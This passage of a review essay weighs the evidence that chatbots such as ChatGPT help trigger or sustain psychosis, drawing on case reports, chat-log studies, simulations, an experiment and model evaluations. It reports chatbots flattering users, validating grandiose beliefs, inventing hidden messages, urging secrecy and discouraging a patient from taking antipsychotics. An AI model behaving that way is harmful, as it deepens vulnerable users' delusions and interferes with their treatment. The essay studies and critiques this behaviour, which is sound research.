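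She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. At first it correctly warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and as she became more convinced, it reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

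Her relapse is the most informative part of the report. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping poorly while travelling, she again developed the delusion about her brother, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot, but maintain from the logs that it helped to form the original delusion. These readings can both be true, because a person who has held a delusion once may need less help to return to it. The relapse doesn't show whether she would have developed the delusion without the chatbot the first time. But lost sleep and a stimulant preceded both episodes,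 and they would be the first explanations to consider if she had never used a chatbot.

Drugs are an even more obvious possible cause in the case that Shah and Morrin (2026) report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties had taken a large dose of psychedelic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, believing that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. He had no known family history of mental illness and no psychiatric history of his own, so in a narrow sense his illness was new (de novo). Shah and Morrin nevertheless consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

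One patient's ChatGPT transcript shows how a chatbot can make an existing psychosis harder to treat. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, including to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him "You're not lost in delusion", said he had been detained in hospital because other people failed to understand his awakening, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice. His care plan on the ward included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

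Interference with treatment is probably the least controversial harm in the clinical literature. Doctors don't need a theory of where delusions come from to recognize it, since they already know that people with psychosis tend to do worse when they stop their medication. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives another example in a clinical vignette. A 19-year-old man already had the delusion that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His clinicians switched him to monthly injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot, and his conviction weakened over about three months. Because they made both changes together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

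Most of the other published cases have similar complications. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, drank energy drinks, and had not slept at all for a week by the time she reached hospital. She later had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which suggests that an illness was already developing. The chatbot may still have hastened it, because she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it. A table of cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a 41-year-old man who had delusions about AI after long use at work. He was sleeping very little, was taking hormone supplements and had been psychotic before.

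Doctors could not rule out an ordinary explanation in any of these patients. The chatbots may still have contributed, since a psychotic episode often has several causes, but these cases leave open whether a chatbot can cause one in someone who has no other obvious reason to become ill.

### The Danish student

In August 2026, Østergaard and the treating psychiatrist published a case that comes closer to answering this question. The patient was a Danish student in his twenties. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He took no drugs, drank little, and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. He was finishing his master's thesis.

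He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The assessment seemed so accurate to him that he felt the chatbot knew him, and he began writing to it much more. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd", rooted in a force as old as the universe. He also believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the new tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT praised these ideas, linked them to events in the news, and urged him not to share them with people who would not understand.

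His family first noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He saw a psychologist a few times and seemed slightly better, then worse. Convinced that something was about to happen on the markets, he spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. A few days later he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he compared himself to Winston Churchill. His case closely resembles that of Østergaard's invented patient with the carbon plan.

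He told the staff that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued it. He agreed to be admitted, then became agitated and threw water at a doctor, and the hospital detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. He left on the fifth day. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic at the time and had known what to say to get out. He had kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies had continued to confirm his beliefs. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and after seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

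The chatbot's role in the case came to light almost by accident. About six months after his discharge, the student read an article on chatbots and delusions in the newspaper *Weekendavisen*, which mentioned that its reporter had looked for Danish cases and found none. The student contacted the reporter, who then interviewed the student's psychiatrist. The psychiatrist had by then read the whole chat log and realized only from reading it how grandiose the delusions had been. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

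The student is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. The report's authors write that they fully agree, which is hard to reconcile with their acknowledgement that they do not know what would have happened without it.

Their best argument is the order of events. The intense conversations began about a month before anyone noticed that he was ill, and the log shows the delusions developing in them. Several common triggers were also absent. He used no drugs, and although his family thought he had slept less on the trip, his smartwatch recorded around eight hours on most nights.

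But the patient was under great strain. A close relative was dying, both of his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, he had a thesis to finish, and a foot injury was keeping him from his regular exercise. Some people have a first manic episode in their twenties after months like that, even without a family history. Uploading 200 pages of his diary for analysis might have been an early sign of rising energy. The report doesn't say when he stopped using ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether he recovered after stopping. Seven healthy months are also too few to rule out bipolar disorder, and if he became manic again without using a chatbot, ChatGPT would seem less likely to have caused the first episode.

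The way the case was found and assessed may also have biased the account. Østergaard learned of it through a newspaper that was looking for exactly this kind of story, and the student settled on his explanation of the cause after he had recovered. Østergaard was also helping to assess a case that supports his own prediction.

Even so, this case is the best published evidence that a chatbot can help start a delusion in someone with no known vulnerability. The log is very good evidence that ChatGPT shaped the delusion and kept it going. The conclusion that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is a reasonable clinical judgement, but it is still a judgement, and it concerns only one man.

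### No comparison group yet

More cases of this kind would help, especially with complete logs, but researchers would still need to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison in a register study or any other study of new cases of psychosis. Vanderbilt's comparison groups can't provide it because everyone in them was already psychotic.

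*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the report on the student, still lists whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in a person with no mental health history as an open question. Self-reports differ from the evidence from clinics, as only 32.4% of the 185 accounts collected for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) mentioned an earlier mental illness.

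A proper comparison would have to be large. At a rate of one first psychotic episode a year for every 5,000 people, 100,000 heavy chatbot users would have 20 a year if chatbots had no effect. Researchers could detect a doubling of the risk, which would raise the number to 40, but they could not tell a 10% increase, to 22, from chance.

An easier first step would be for doctors to ask patients about their chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues want a "technological history" to be a routine part of psychiatric assessment, covering which chatbots a patient uses, how much, at what hours, and whether the patient will share the transcripts. In the student's case, that would have revealed the log during his admission instead of months later. Sarma's group in San Francisco is working with Stanford University on a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment records. It should show more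 reliably whether symptoms or heavy use came first. But UCSF Magazine reports that the San Francisco researchers are recruiting from the university's own psychiatric clinics, so the study will not include people who use chatbots heavily and stay well.

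## Whether a chatbot's agreement drives the delusion: user accounts, chat logs and experiments

Even when a chatbot seems to have contributed to a delusion, a case report rarely shows which feature of the conversation did the damage. Østergaard's answer is sycophancy, working in a loop:

1. Training on users' approval makes the chatbot more likely to agree with them.
2. A user prone to psychosis mentions an idea that is slightly odd, and the chatbot supports it.
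3. The user becomes more confident and returns with a stronger version of the idea.
4. The chatbot supports that too, and the exchange repeats until the idea has become a delusion.

Training can almost certainly favour agreement, since OpenAI described this happening in its account of the GPT-4o update. It is much harder to show that the chatbot's support causes the user's growing confidence, because someone who is becoming psychotic may grow more certain of an idea whatever anyone says about it.

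Agreement may also be only part of what the chatbot contributes. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) distinguish sycophancy from two other behaviors, copying the user's language and building new content from the user's life. They cite press reports about the man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who later killed his mother. He had asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it reportedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. ChatGPT made up the message as well as agreeing that there was one. Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may matter most of the three, but they present their account as a hypothesis.

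### Mania and a conversation with ChatGPT

In his later editorial, Østergaard proposed that a chatbot could feed a manic episode without confirming any false belief. It might reinforce the person's elated mood, keep pace with their racing thoughts, encourage them sexually, or keep them up all night.

He tried this out on a free ChatGPT account, writing as though he were hypomanic (mildly manic). ChatGPT congratulated him, followed him from subject to subject and kept asking for more. It drafted a flirtatious text message to a waitress he had supposedly met during a family dinner, and a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he revealed what he was doing and asked whether it could see the problem, it said yes and listed the risks.

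This shows little more than that ChatGPT could respond in this way. Østergaard acknowledges that it was a single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. He had no comparison, such as the same requests from someone in an ordinary mood. He was not manic, so the test could not show how such replies affect a manic person. The chatbot's admission at the end is weak evidence, because he had asked a leading question and an agreeable chatbot would probably say yes.

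The published cases differ in how much sleep the person had lost. The man in Shah and Morrin's report had barely slept for six nights. Shah and Morrin suggest that ChatGPT, by replying grandiosely and mirroring his mood, could have made his thoughts feel more significant, and that delusions may then have arisen to explain that feeling. But he had also taken several drugs. The Danish student seems to have slept normally on most nights, so lost sleep does not explain his mania well.

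### What users and relatives reported

The 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* came through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

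The chatbot did not necessarily disagree or stay neutral in the other 52. The form for relatives did not ask what the chatbot had written, so the raters could count validation only if somebody happened to mention it, and many relatives may never have seen the conversations. But people who report harm to a support group already believe the chatbot was to blame, which could make them more likely to describe it as encouraging. The researchers had no chat logs to check.

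The raters also found the accounts hard to judge. Before a third rater settled their disagreements, they agreed in 70.8% of cases on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of the 102 accounts and persecutory beliefs in 35. The researchers suggest that sycophancy might explain why grandiose beliefs were more common, and a flattering chatbot probably would encourage them. But mania also makes them more likely, and nobody had examined these people to see how many were manic.

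### Nineteen people's chat logs

Chat logs are much better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than users' accounts, because they don't rely on memory. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, who came through an online survey, the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

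They defined 28 kinds of message and had one of Google's Gemini 3 models label the whole collection. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

By these labels, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper). But the definition is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said, which a chatbot might also do in an ordinary conversation. The share of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, 37.5%, is more informative.

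After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, although people in love with a chatbot would presumably keep talking anyway. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

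Every log came from someone who had shown signs of delusions, so we can't tell from the study whether chatbots were more sycophantic with these 19 users than with other people. If they were sycophantic just as often with healthy users, sycophancy alone would not explain why these users became ill. The study is also limited mostly to GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the conversations.

Moore and colleagues interviewed many of the same people and report that their accounts matched the logs. Østergaard had asked for interviews with patients. These interviews are a start, but most of the participants had identified themselves as harmed, and the researchers generally had no diagnoses for them.

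### Who was influencing whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used what appear to be largely the same logs to study whether the chatbots were influencing the users or merely echoing them. They found that 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages endorsed a delusion. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, which gives each message more chances to contain something delusional, so this gap does not show that the chatbots were influencing the users.

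In the researchers' statistical model, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot raises the odds that later messages from both will be delusional, and this effect fades with each turn. The model fitted the logs much less well when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

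Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted somewhat longer, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional message by a little under half. The chatbot's effect on itself was the strongest cumulatively, roughly tripling the odds.

This is hard to explain by sycophancy alone. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Once it has endorsed a delusion, perhaps to please the user, it may keep doing so to stay consistent. A developer who reduced flattery would still need to make sure that the chatbot could correct itself after a bad reply.

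Mehta and colleagues caution that predicting a message is not the same as causing it. If someone becomes manic over a long night, the messages on both sides may grow more delusional together. The labelling could also exaggerate the influence. The program that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have led it to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional too.

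### Why a rational user could still be misled

A simulation can isolate the effect of agreement, because the researcher decides how the user thinks. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This user has no illness and reasons correctly, but starts from one false assumption, that the chatbot chooses its evidence impartially.

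To apply their probabilities to an example, suppose a man starts out 50% confident in a method for predicting share prices that doesn't in fact work. Two new test results come in every day, and the chatbot tells him about one. A result looks good with probability 3/5 if the method works and 2/5 if it doesn't, so each good result he hears about multiplies his odds that the method works by 1.5.

| Good results in a row | His confidence in the method |
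|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99% |

An impartial chatbot would report a good result only 40% of the time, and he would eventually learn that the method is useless. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead him without lying. When he says the method works, it reports a good result if either of the two results is good, which happens 64% of the time. When he says it doesn't, it reports a good result only if both are good, which happens 16% of the time.

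In the simulation, the more confident a user is in an idea, the more often they express it. Once the man is more than about 71% confident, the next result he hears is more likely to be good than bad, and his confidence tends to keep rising. Three good results at the start are enough to take him past that point.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% certain of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made it less common, as did making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but even the two together did not eliminate it.

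This shows that selective agreement is enough to mislead a careful reasoner, but not that patients become deluded this way. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and starts out undecided. Someone who began by giving an idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 confirmations in a row to reach 99%, compared with 12 for the man in the example. The model therefore better explains how a person goes from doubt to certainty than how a bizarre idea becomes credible in the first place. It also assumes an ideal reasoner, who would give up the false belief when shown enough evidence against it, whereas a delusion by definition persists despite such evidence.

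### An experiment with volunteers

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people recruited online. The volunteers saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a narrower guess, such as "increases by 2", is tempting. Over three rounds, the volunteers told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers.

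All the volunteers used GPT-5.1, but its instructions differed by group. In one group, it chose numbers that fitted the volunteer's guess. In another, it chose numbers that fitted the true rule but contradicted the guess. A third group received even numbers from a random list, and a fourth used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on choosing numbers.

| Numbers the volunteer received | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
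|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's default choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, and hardly any of them found the rule. Their results were statistically similar to those of people whose chatbot had been told to confirm their guesses.

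In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which numbers to choose. Of the people in this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share in the default group. Batista and Griffiths do not report directly testing that difference, so it may be due to chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

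The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident in a wrong answer. But the rise in confidence was small, the task typically took about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the numbers. The volunteers were members of the public who were not chosen for being prone to psychosis. People with psychosis often reach conclusions on little evidence, so a chatbot's agreement might affect them more, or it might add very little once they are already certain.

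Østergaard had asked for experiments that measure thoughts, mood and brain activity. This one measured confidence in a guess, which is a small part of measuring thoughts. A trial could go further, without trying to make anyone ill, by randomly assigning some heavy users to a less agreeable chatbot and checking whether their unusual beliefs weakened.

### How newer chatbots respond

Most of the evidence from logs concerns GPT-4o, and some later models behave much better. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had other models write the next reply for each. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies, and a reply counted as delusional if it endorsed a delusion, implied that the chatbot was conscious, referred to its "awakening", or exaggerated its abilities.

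| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The original figure is so high partly because the researchers picked the worst stretches of the logs. Comparing GPT-5.4 with a rerun of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement. However, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models were not always better.

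The models in this test had to continue conversations that another chatbot had already led astray. In *Lost in Delusion*, each model instead held its own conversation with a simulated user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, while four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61%. When asked, these models could usually recognise that the user was distressed. Telling them to assess the distress before replying did not make them less likely to confirm the delusion, but telling them to check for delusions and then plan a suitable response did.

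Neither test includes the newest models of late 2026, and good scores would not prove that a chatbot is safe for patients. The simulated conversations lasted only 16 turns, and the main version of *DelusionEval* used excerpts of at most 20 messages. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation, its rate of delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points for every 100 messages. Someone who has been writing to the same chatbot for weeks may therefore get worse answers than those recorded in these tests.
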